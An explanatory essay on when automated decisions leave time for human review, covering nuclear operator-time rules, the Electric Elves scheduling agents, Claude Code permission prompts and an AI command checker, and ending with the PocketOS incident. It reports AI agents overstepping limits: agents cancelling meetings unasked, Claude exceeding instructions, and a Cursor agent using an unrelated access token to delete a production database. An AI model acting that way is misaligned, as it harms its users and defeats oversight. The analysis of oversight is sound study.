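# When an AI decision leaves time for human review, and who is accountable when it does not

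## What human review of an automated decision requires

Human review of an automated decision means that a person looks at what a machine has decided, or is about to do, and can still change it. Banks, hospitals, welfare offices and armies rely on it to guard against machine error, and some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require it. Whether it works depends first on how much time the reviewer has, which varies greatly between decisions.

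Two invented cases differ in how much time they leave for human review. In the first, a company's treasury software prepares a $20 million payment to a supplier at ten in the morning and queues it for release. The bank accepts payments until four, so an employee has six hours to phone the supplier and confirm the account number, which takes perhaps fifteen minutes. In the second, a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour when its sensors detect a stationary object 70 metres ahead. Under hard braking (8 metres per second squared), the car needs about 48 metres to stop, so it must start braking within the first 22 metres, which it covers in about 0.8 seconds. After that, braking can only soften the collision.

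### Enough time for one decision

The *decision window* runs from when a person could first learn of a decision to the last moment when changing it still prevents the harm. *Review time* is how long a competent person needs to notice the decision, understand it, judge it and act. Review can help only if the window is longer than the review time. The payment leaves hours to spare, but in the car, even an attentive driver who takes 1.5 seconds to see the object, recognise it and press the brake is 0.7 seconds too late.

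The start and end of the window are easy to misjudge. It opens when the person can learn of the decision, which may be long after the software made it. If the alert about the payment reaches the employee at ten to four, the window is ten minutes and the telephone check no longer fits. The window closes when the harm becomes unavoidable, often before anybody can see the harm coming. For the car, that is 48 metres short of the object. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a similar "critical window" in which an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. Nuclear engineers use a fixed figure, the 30-minute rule, which leaves the first half hour of an accident to automatic systems.

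Review time depends on what the reviewer has to decide. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows a traffic offence. Refusing can also take longer than approving, because a refusal often needs written reasons, while an approval needs only a click. A reviewer who is short of time therefore has a reason to approve regardless of the merits.

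### Enough time for all the decisions

A reviewer can have ample time for any single decision and still too little for all of them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI lets outsiders submit more and more material that a person must check:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of decisions that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one takes at the required depth, and C is *review capacity*, the total reviewer time the organisation has in that period.

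Suppose a company's software makes 1,000 decisions a day and each needs five minutes of review. That comes to about 83 hours of review a day. Eleven people could do it if each reviewed for eight hours without a break. If each spends only six hours a day reviewing, the company needs fourteen.

When capacity falls short, either some decisions go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review. Naito gives the number of missed errors as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of decisions, p the chance that a decision is wrong, and d the chance that the reviewer catches the error. If 1% of the 1,000 decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, they find nine and miss one. If the volume doubles while the staff stays the same, and hurried reviewers catch only 60%, they find twelve and miss eight. The organisation sees only the errors its reviewers caught, which have risen from nine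 to twelve, so review appears to be working better than before.

There is some evidence that time pressure has this effect. When patent examiners are promoted, their office allots them fewer hours per application. In research that Naito cites, they then search less and grant more patents, and those they grant are on average less likely to be valid. Hiring only delays the shortfall. If the workload grows 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity postpones it by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but nobody has measured L and C well enough to say at what load a given office stops reviewing cases properly. The prediction of steady growth also applies only where outsiders control the volume of work, and a treasury department largely controls its own.

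### Speed and volume are different problems

Some decisions are too fast for human review, even if they are rare. A driver may go years without needing an emergency stop, but extra reviewers would not lengthen the 0.8 seconds available for one. Other decisions could wait all day, but there are too many to review. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents, says that review gets worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

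The effect of volume on human review has been measured most clearly with programming agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, can ask the developer for permission before it runs a command and wait for an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Of those testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

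These figures support only limited conclusions, because the testers worked in a trial environment where a bad command threatened nothing of theirs, and because Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with its own automatic check. Low stakes less easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were low throughout the session. Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, developers approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Developers may look harder at plans because they are rarer and involve larger decisions, but plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

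When decisions arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, the backlog can use up the time available for review. If ten reviewers handle the 1,000 daily decisions instead of eleven, they clear 960 a day and leave 40. After 18 working days the backlog is 720 decisions, which is six hours of work for the whole team. The $20 million payment is the same as before, but if the team takes cases in order of arrival, it now reaches a reviewer only as its window closes.

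### Four ways to involve a person

With *approval before action*, often called "human in the loop", the system must wait until a person says yes. The software pauses, shows the reviewer the relevant facts, then records the reviewer's decision and follows it. This gives the person the most control, but it requires enough time for review and enough reviewers.

With *monitoring*, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. The person doesn't have to approve each action, but an action goes ahead unless they stop it. The National Academies' *Supervisory Control Systems* describes operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", whose important interventions are rare and unpredictable. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a related problem the irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell,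 Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates her point that the more a system does by itself, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation decay, which leaves the operator least ready when intervention matters most.

A time-limited veto falls between approval and monitoring. The idea goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles that proposed ten levels of automation, from full human control to a computer that ignores the human. At one level, as *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) summarizes it, the computer allows "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". A British industry code for uncrewed vessels, reproduced in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), has a similar level at which the vessel reports its planned action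 and carries it out unless the operator objects within a certain time.

Neither scale specifies how long a person has to veto a decision, so two seconds and two days count as the same level, though only two days leaves room for review. Some later uses of the original scale are more at fault for this than the scale itself. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the idea that a system is either automated or not, and never meant their levels to guide designers. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* objects to using a single scale, because it implies that more automation must mean less human control, and treats automation and human control as separate dimensions.

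With *limits set in advance*, a person sets the rules and the system acts alone within them. A treasurer might let software release any payment under $50,000 to a supplier already on an approved list. The treasurer then reviews one rule, without time pressure, instead of thousands of payments. Similarly, engineers decide months ahead under what conditions a car's emergency braking will activate. Such rules can fail in cases that nobody foresaw when writing them. Limits can also determine which decisions go to the machine and which go to a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automatic handling for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible, novel or high-impact ones.

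With *review afterwards*, a person checks all or some of the decisions after they take effect. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives a 10% sample as an example. For the company with 1,000 decisions a day, that means 100 reviews taking a little over eight hours, roughly one person's daily work. But if ten of the day's decisions are wrong, a random sample of that size misses all ten about one time in three. Sampling is a good way to discover that a rule is bad, but it is unlikely to catch an error in any particular customer's case.

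### Buying time, and what happens when nobody answers

An organisation can sometimes lengthen the window. *Buying time* means delaying or slowing an action so that a person can decide, even though this has some disadvantage. If the car from the beginning slowed to 50 kilometres an hour, it would need only 12 metres to stop. The same 70 metres of warning would then leave about 4.2 seconds instead of 0.8, though the journey would take longer. For overloaded reviewers, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load per person, above which the organisation must slow the system down, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

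Any system that waits for a person also needs a *safe fallback*, which is what it does if no one responds in time. Treasury software can hold the payment, and a car can stop. Both fallbacks carry risk, because a held payment may put the company in default and a car stopped in a fast lane is an obstacle. How long to wait must also be calculated, since each further minute does some harm and only somewhat raises the chance of an answer.

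### What a reviewer needs besides time

Mitchell and colleagues warn that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. The EDPS, following work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four things an overseer needs: a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. An overseer also needs competence, because information is of little use to someone who cannot interpret it.

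Two of the EDPS's cases show these conditions failing in offices where no single decision was especially urgent. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits. Their targets rewarded the number of notices sent, and many staff passed the demands on without proper review. More time for review would have done little to help the advisers whose managers forbade changes, or the Australian staff while those targets remained in place.

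A person must also be able to stop or reverse the action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, makes reversibility one of five criteria for how much autonomy to allow, along with consequence, urgency, ease of checking and exposure to attackers. Reversibility can make a decision less urgent. If the bank can recall a payment for two days after release, the decision window stays open for that time.

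To test whether its reviewers can change outcomes, an organisation can insert known errors into the queue and count how many they catch. Both *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* and the EDPS recommend this. The EDPS also recommends setting a workload quota for each shift and giving reviewers the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It warns against using reviewers to compensate for a bad product, because a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm is not fit for use.

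### Automation bias, accountability and liability

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Expertise offers limited protection against this bias. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Both experienced and inexperienced readers were significantly less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

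The bias undermines the usual case for a second check. If a machine errs in 10% of cases and a reviewer misses 10% of errors, 1% of cases end in an undetected error, provided the two fail independently. Ghanem observes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, and proposes measuring the effect as a ratio of the share of the machine's own errors that the reviewer misses to the share missed among errors planted separately. A reviewer who misses half of the machine's errors and a tenth of the planted ones has a ratio of 5, and undetected errors rise from 1% of cases to 5%.

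*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. *Liability* is the legal obligation to pay or be punished for harm. One can apply without the other. An insurer may pay for a crash without anyone explaining why the car failed to brake, and a treasurer may lose their job over a payment that no court would order them to reimburse. Either can also fall on someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm. The researcher M. C. Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", a term Naito adopts. The EDPS holds that organisations should not use a human reviewer to deflect accountability for what their systems do, and its checklist calls for analysing the root causes of a failure instead of looking for a scapegoat. If a clerk had 1,000 files to approve in one shift, that analysis would have to include the manager who decided on the staffing.

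## Nuclear power plants: the 30-minute rule

Nuclear regulators specify how long a plant must stay safe before anyone has to act, which is about 30 minutes in Britain and much of Western Europe. If a fault could cause serious harm sooner than that, automatic systems must deal with it, and designers may not count on the operators. The fullest explanation is in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors.

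The guide interprets two principles. ESS.8 covers "fast-acting faults", typically those that develop in less than 30 minutes. Safety systems should respond to these automatically, with no need for human action. ESS.9 covers faults that people help to handle. The company running the plant must show that its safety systems can work unaided for long enough, about 30 minutes, and that staff then have time to notice the problem, diagnose it, plan a response and carry it out.

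Some protection systems must act much faster. WENRA (2020), the association of Western European nuclear regulators, requires at least one system that can shut a reactor down within 4 to 6 seconds.

### The timeline from T0 to T4

ONR divides an event into stages. In the invented example below, a tank of radioactive liquid loses its normal cooling, and someone in the control room must start a backup system.

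| Point | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs a safety system to act | 10:00 |
| T1 | The operators receive the alert | 10:01 |
| Tp | The operators have diagnosed the fault and are ready to act (an estimate) | 10:13 |
| T2 | The earliest time at which the company may count on their action | 10:31 |
| Tc | The operators finish the action (an estimate) | 10:40 |
| T3 | The last moment at which the safety system can start and still work | 10:50 |
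| T4 | The plant is in a safe, stable state | 11:05 |

The decision window, from T1 to T3, is 49 minutes in this example. Engineers find T3 by modelling the fault and the plant's response. They estimate Tp and Tc by analysing the task or by watching crews do it in a simulator. They must also allow for operators who are busy with something else when the alarm sounds. The crew is probably ready at 10:13, but the company may not count on any action before 10:31, 30 minutes after the alert. Those 18 minutes are a margin in case the estimate is too optimistic. If the crew starts the nine-minute task at 10:31, it finishes ten minutes before the deadline.

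Now suppose the liquid heats faster and T3 is 10:25. By the company's estimate, the operators could start work at 10:13 and finish at 10:22, with three minutes to spare. The design still fails the test, so the backup cooling must start automatically. Thirty minutes is only the minimum for diagnosis. If diagnosis takes 40 minutes, T2 moves to 10:41 and the task ends at 10:50. The design then fails even with the original deadline, because Tc must come before T3.

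Work outside the control room takes longer. If the operators have to send a colleague to a valve eight minutes' walk away, the work in the original example ends at 10:48, with two minutes left. The clock does not restart when new information arrives, but the company must still show there is enough time for each later task.

### When the clock starts

The British and Western European rules both use 30 minutes, but WENRA, the Western European body, counts from the event that sets off the accident, while Britain's ONR counts from when the operators are alerted. For many events these moments nearly coincide. But suppose the tank's cooling had failed unnoticed at 9:40, the temperature had reached the limit at 10:00, and the operators had been alerted at 10:01. WENRA's 30 minutes would end at 10:10, only nine minutes after the alert, while ONR's would end at 10:31.

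The British rule may be about to change. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, merges ESS.8 and ESS.9 into one principle and counts the 30 minutes "from the fault". Read literally, this wording is closer to how WENRA counts the time. If a fault develops silently, much of the 30 minutes could pass before the operators know about it. ONR (2026) describes the revision as a simplification that follows international standards, and plans to publish the final text by the end of the year.

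### Operators may start a safety system but not stop it

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Emergency pumps came on automatically, as they should have. But the operators were used to keeping the water at a set level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and they feared that the system was filling up completely. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the accident concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had not cut the flow.

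The British rule addresses this kind of mistake. ONR accepts that operators may see the need for a safety system before it starts automatically, and they should then be able to start it themselves. They may also step in if the system fails to work properly. But during the 30 minutes, they should have no means of switching off or turning down a system that is responding correctly while the protection signal still requires it. WENRA's position is less absolute, in that designs should minimise the chance that operators defeat the protection system, but the system should not block correct actions in an accident.

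The asymmetry makes sense because the two mistakes usually have very different consequences. Starting emergency cooling needlessly may interrupt production, but stopping it while it is still needed can destroy the core. Needless starts still carry some risk, and ONR also asks designers to minimise them.

The correct response depends on the signal, whatever the operators believe. That matters because the crew at Three Mile Island thought they were protecting the plant. It is less clear that a 30-minute lock would have saved the reactor, since the flow was too low for extended periods that day. Dickinson College's *October 30 1979* lists mechanical malfunction and mismanagement alongside operator error as the causes the commission cited. The commission also noted that the US regulator had concentrated on large pipe breaks.

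### When less than 30 minutes is enough

ONR gives a crane driver as an example of someone who may need much less than half an hour. The driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, each is obvious, and the response is always to stop the crane. More generally, a company may argue that 30 minutes is too cautious for someone working out on the plant when:

- the person is directly involved in the task;
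- a clear and unambiguous signal shows that a fault has begun;
- there is little or nothing to decide;
- nothing else demands the person's attention;
- the action is simple;
- all the necessary information and equipment is at hand;
- clear feedback shows that the action has worked.

The first condition distinguishes the crane driver from someone supervising an automated car, who also needs time to resume control, called takeover time. At nuclear chemical plants, where the right response may simply be to leave the building, the company can also claim less than 30 minutes if its analysis supports that figure.

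Existing plants that rely on earlier action in the control room are assessed case by case. The company must show why automation is not reasonably practicable, and that the alarms, instructions and training make the action reliable. The rule covers only the accidents that designers plan for. For more severe accidents, ONR advises inspectors to treat claims of quick human action with considerable caution, because operators know such events only from exercises and limited simulations.

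### Where the 30 minutes come from

The 30-minute figure is a design principle, not a measurement of how long operators need. It is meant to make companies install safety systems large enough to work without early help from operators. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, facing many alarms and not yet sure what is happening. ONR says the figure is "not based on a systematic analysis", and that any such analysis would give different answers for different events and plants.

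That premise is plausible and supports some delay, but it doesn't show that the delay should be 30 minutes. An operator can still be wrong at minute 31, and ONR notes that time is never the only influence on performance and may not be the main one. The advantage of a fixed figure is that it is hard to argue down. In the example with the 10:25 deadline, the company had an estimate that its operators would finish in time, and an optimistic estimate is easy to produce when the alternative is expensive equipment.

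### The American attempt to set a time

In the United States, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), an industry standard known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, set time tests for deciding whether an operator could perform a safety action or the plant needed automatic protection or a redesign. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been looking for such a criterion since 1978 under generic issue B-17.

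In March 1982, NRC analysts estimated what more automation would achieve. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, they assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. Because these rates were assumed, they are not evidence that automatic controls are a hundred times more reliable than operators under stress.

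The rates also had little effect on the result. The analysts attributed 112,000 man-rem of expected radiation dose, summed over everyone exposed, to operator error, and half of that to the early period. They assumed that operators took 10% of the early actions and that half of those would be automated:

56,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 2,800 man-rem

Allowing for failures of the automatic controls reduces the saving by only 1%. If stressed operators failed once in 1,000 times instead of once in 100, the saving would fall by just 9%. The share of the work done by operators mattered more. The analysts assumed that operators took half of the later actions, so the calmer period accounted for about 5,000 of the 7,800 man-rem saved. Automation would cost an estimated $72 million. The NRC gave the issue medium priority and acknowledged that a more rigorous analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost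 by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

In 1995, the NRC's staff proposed endorsing the 1994 edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8. The agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected in *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.164* (1995). The committee found "no technical basis" for the standard's minimum times and said that comparison with simulator exercises did not show them to be suitably cautious. Three members added that the staff had relied on experiments that had not been independently peer-reviewed and whose data the staff had not seen.

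The staff eventually dropped the idea of a time criterion, and the NRC closed B-17 in 2000 without new requirements. ACRS's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) reports the staff's argument that changes since Three Mile Island had dealt with the concern and that requiring more automation would not be worth the cost. The changes included better training, plant-specific simulators, and emergency procedures based on symptoms. These procedures let operators respond to what the instruments show before finding the cause, which reduces the time they need for review but does not change the time available.

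American companies still could not freely replace automatic protection with human action. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a change at the Salem plant in New Jersey that left operators 11.3 minutes to switch the source of emergency cooling water after a small leak. The company had tested crews on a simulator, but the simulator could not reproduce the valve failure that would leave them the least time. The NRC found the evidence inadequate. It also used ANSI/ANS-58.8 to judge such changes, which allows people to perform a safety action only if a single wrong manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements.

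At Prairie Island in Minnesota, a test showed that an emergency water intake could not supply enough water after an earthquake. The company decided that operators would shut off less important equipment, and gave them time by assuming that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would last an hour. The NRC took enforcement action against the company, including a civil penalty, for relying on its operators without first getting the regulator's approval. No operator had made a mistake, and there had been no accident. In Britain, ONR also places responsibility on the company, stating that the holder of a nuclear site licence cannot delegate its prime responsibility for safety.

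### What carries over to systems that learn

A conventional protection system responds to a small set of specified conditions, such as a temperature or pressure crossing a fixed limit. ONR asks companies to identify those variables, show that they are sufficient, and write the limits into the plant's operating rules. The design should avoid complexity, and people should be able to alter its logic only through secured maintenance. An inspector can therefore work out beforehand what the system will do. A system trained on data may react to combinations of readings that nobody listed, and retraining can change its reactions.

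This makes the ban on overriding hard to apply to learned systems. When a conventional system responds, a reading beyond its limit shows that the response is correct. A learned system may have no such test, so a ban on overriding it would protect its mistakes along with its correct actions. But without the ban, an operator who misunderstands the plant's condition can again switch off the system protecting it. One solution is to back up the learned system with a simpler one. Both ONR and WENRA look to a second, different system where a company cannot demonstrate that a computer-based one is reliable enough. The learned system could then manage normal operation, while a conventional system that neither it nor the operators can override shuts the plant down at fixed limits.

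The 30-minute figure suits reactor control rooms, where diagnosis can be difficult, but it has no special authority elsewhere. ONR accepts that it may have limited value even at simpler nuclear facilities. The timeline is more widely useful, though T1 may be the hardest point to establish for learning systems. A conventional system raises an alarm when a reading crosses a known limit, but a learned one can make a bad decision while every reading looks normal, so staff may get no alert before T3.

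## Software agents: when to ask a person and how long to wait

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as sending messages or running commands. When it needs a person's decision, it can ask and wait, but the person may be busy or asleep, and the delay may cause harm. Nuclear regulators chose a single figure, 30 minutes, to cover very different accidents. An agent can instead work out a separate waiting time for each decision, as did an office assistant built by researchers at the University of Southern California in 2000.

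### Electric Elves

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a system that ten people in a research group used from June to December 2000. Each user had an agent, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, found presenters for the group's research meetings and ordered lunch. It could reach its user through an office computer, a mobile phone or a handheld organiser.

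Friday's hardest job was to decide whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but if Friday asked and got no answer, everyone else waited in the meeting room. Friday could also postpone the meeting, which gave the user longer to reply but disrupted other people's schedules. Or it could announce on its own whether the user was coming.

The first version learned from examples. When a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked what the user wanted, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. Early tests were promising. But when the rules told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues wasted their time in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after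 which Friday acted alone. This helped, but once the system ran around the clock it made some serious mistakes:

- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.
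- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after the limit ran out.

The time limit contributed to two of these mistakes. The limit was five minutes whether an error would be trivial or embarrassing, and when it expired, the decision went back to the agent, which had asked a person because it wasn't good at making it. The 50 postponements happened instead because each delay was minor and the agent never considered their combined effect.

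### Asking, waiting and buying time

The replacement planned a sequence of steps in advance. In the researchers' notation, H means that the human has the decision and A means that the agent makes it. H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, then acts. D means that the agent accepts some inconvenience to gain time, for instance by postponing the meeting. In HDHA, the agent asks, postpones if there is no reply, keeps waiting, and finally acts alone. The first version of Friday had used H with no time limit, and then H(5)A for every decision.

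The model compares sequences using four quantities:

- the quality of each party's decision, which combines the chance of a mistake with its cost;
- the probability of a reply over time, which depended on where the user was (replies took five minutes on average at an office computer and an hour by handheld);
- the cost of waiting, which rises until some deadline and then stops;
- the price of buying time, and how much waiting cost it saves.

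For a sequence that asks a person, waits until time T and then acts, the expected value is:

∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by T, Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the penalty for waiting. The first term covers cases in which the person replies by T, and the second covers cases in which the person doesn't.

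With the researchers' estimates for a small meeting and a user in the office, acting alone scored 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking with a well-chosen time limit scored 41.9. Also postponing the meeting barely changed the 41.9. When the user was away from the department, postponing lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.0, because it carried a penalty and the user was unlikely to answer anyway.

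### How long to wait

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose replies arrive at a constant rate of r per minute, and a human decision is worth G more than the agent's. The chance of a reply in the next minute is roughly r, so waiting that minute is worth about r × G. The agent should keep waiting while each minute of delay costs less than that. If the mean reply time is 10 minutes and G is $5,000, then r is 0.1 and the limit is $500 a minute.

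In this example, whether the agent should wait depends on the cost per minute of delay, not on how long it has already waited. If delay costs $300 a minute, the average wait costs $3,000 and gains $5,000, and those expected amounts are the same after an hour without a reply as at the start. If delay costs $600 a minute, the average wait costs $6,000, so the agent should act at once. Scerri and colleagues derive the general result that an agent that was right to ask should take the decision back only if the expected cost of further waiting at some point exceeds the difference in quality. This never happens when costs don't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant.

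A time limit makes sense when one of these things changes. Suppose delay costs $20 a minute after one minute, $40 after two, and so on. After 25 minutes it costs $500 a minute, and the agent should then act if no one has replied. A person would have replied by then in about 92% of cases.

The lack of a reply can also indicate whether the reviewer is there. Suppose there is an even chance that the reviewer has gone home and won't answer. At the start, the agent should then accept a delay cost of at most only $250 a minute. After ten minutes without a reply, the chance that the reviewer is still there has dropped to 27%, and the limit to about $134 a minute. After twenty minutes, the limit is $60. If the delay costs $150 a minute, the agent should therefore wait at first, but for less than ten minutes.

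Buying time is worthwhile only in some cases. Suppose delay costs $600 a minute and the agent can pay $1,000 to suspend that cost for ten minutes. If the mean reply time is 10 minutes, the chance of an answer in that period is 63%, which is worth about $3,160, so the agent should pay. If the mean is 100 minutes, the chance is under 10%, which is worth less than $500, so the agent should not pay. It should not pay if the mean is one minute either, because waiting without the suspension would cost only $600 on average. In the researchers' model, too, buying time is most valuable when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely.

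The penalty for postponing a meeting also affects how often Friday consults its user. The researchers varied this penalty and counted in how many of 2,800 possible situations Friday would ask. The count was highest for penalties in a middle range. When the penalty is small, a mistake does little harm and the agent can decide alone. When it is very large, the agent can safely rule out postponing. In between, the right choice is less obvious and the user's judgement is more useful.

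The same rise and fall appeared across different penalties for keeping colleagues waiting, but the reason differed at the highest penalties. There the agent acted alone because the penalty for waiting on an unanswered question was too high, even though its own decisions were poor. High autonomy can therefore mean that an agent decides well or only that nobody has time to answer it. These results are counts of situations in the agent's computed plans, not measurements of how the office ran.

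### What happened in the office

Electric Elves monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own. With the planning version, no agent repeated the earlier serious mistakes. The plan effectively ruled out a fourth postponement of the same meeting, and users could add their own rules. Some barred their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and a user could require the agent to ask before acting in the last five minutes before a meeting. As a side effect, some people started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

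This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the researchers were assessing their own system in their own group, where a mistake would only annoy a colleague. They also found that elaborate planning isn't always necessary. Circumstances for choosing presenters varied so little from week to week that a simple rule worked about as well. Three lines of code that waited for the team leader and then acted closed the bidding at nearly the same times as the full planner.

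The office model assumes that a user who replies is right. This was reasonable when the question was whether the user would be at a meeting by three o'clock, but it is much less reasonable when a programmer must approve a long series of technical commands. If the programmer approves them without reading them, G falls towards zero, and so does the value of waiting for an answer.

### What the logs of coding agents can show

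The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is higher than the 93% Anthropic reported in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic does not say whether it measured both rates the same way, so the difference is poor evidence that users are becoming less careful.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each step more often, but also interrupt it more. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets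 this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

That is a plausible reading, and it describes a move from approving actions in advance to monitoring them. But we can't tell from the logs how well people monitor. Users who reach 750 sessions differ from those who give up after ten, and they may attempt harder tasks. Someone who has turned off the prompts also has more reason to interrupt, because the agent no longer stops for approval. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this is useful, ordinary collaboration, but it is weak evidence of whether the same people would notice a dangerous command.

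Approval rates are also a poor measure of review quality. If two developers each see 1,000 prompts, 30 of them dangerous, one might refuse exactly those 30 while the other refuses 30 harmless commands and approves every dangerous one. Both would have an approval rate of 97%. Telling them apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous. The experiment in which paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands is therefore more informative than millions of ordinary approvals.

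The logs are evidence of how much review people have given up. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic can't see every check that its customers make later, so the true rates of human involvement may be higher.

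Anthropic's alternative is a second AI model that reviews commands before they run. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the planted commands. In real sessions that its safety system had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with automatic checking. That comparison is suggestive at best, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

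The checker did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic says the checker is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. After the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must turn to a person. If it is running where there is no one to ask, the process ends.

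### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its live data on a storage volume hosted by Railway, a cloud provider. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that data. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane*, an entry named after PocketOS's founder, dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

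Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the fullest account of the damage. Leib's (2026) ABC News article, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports the recovery.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | During a routine task in a test environment, the agent runs into a problem with login credentials and deletes a volume. It takes nine seconds. Within ten minutes, Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. |
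| Saturday 25 April | Customers arrive to collect cars, and the rental companies have no record of them. Crane rebuilds bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and restores a backup that is three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he publishes his account. |
| Sunday 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data. Cooper says this took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. |
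| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its explanation and says that it has changed how deletion works. |

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It made the deletion with an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage internet domain names and says he did not know it could also delete live data. Railway's API, its interface for software, carried out the request immediately, without requiring confirmation.

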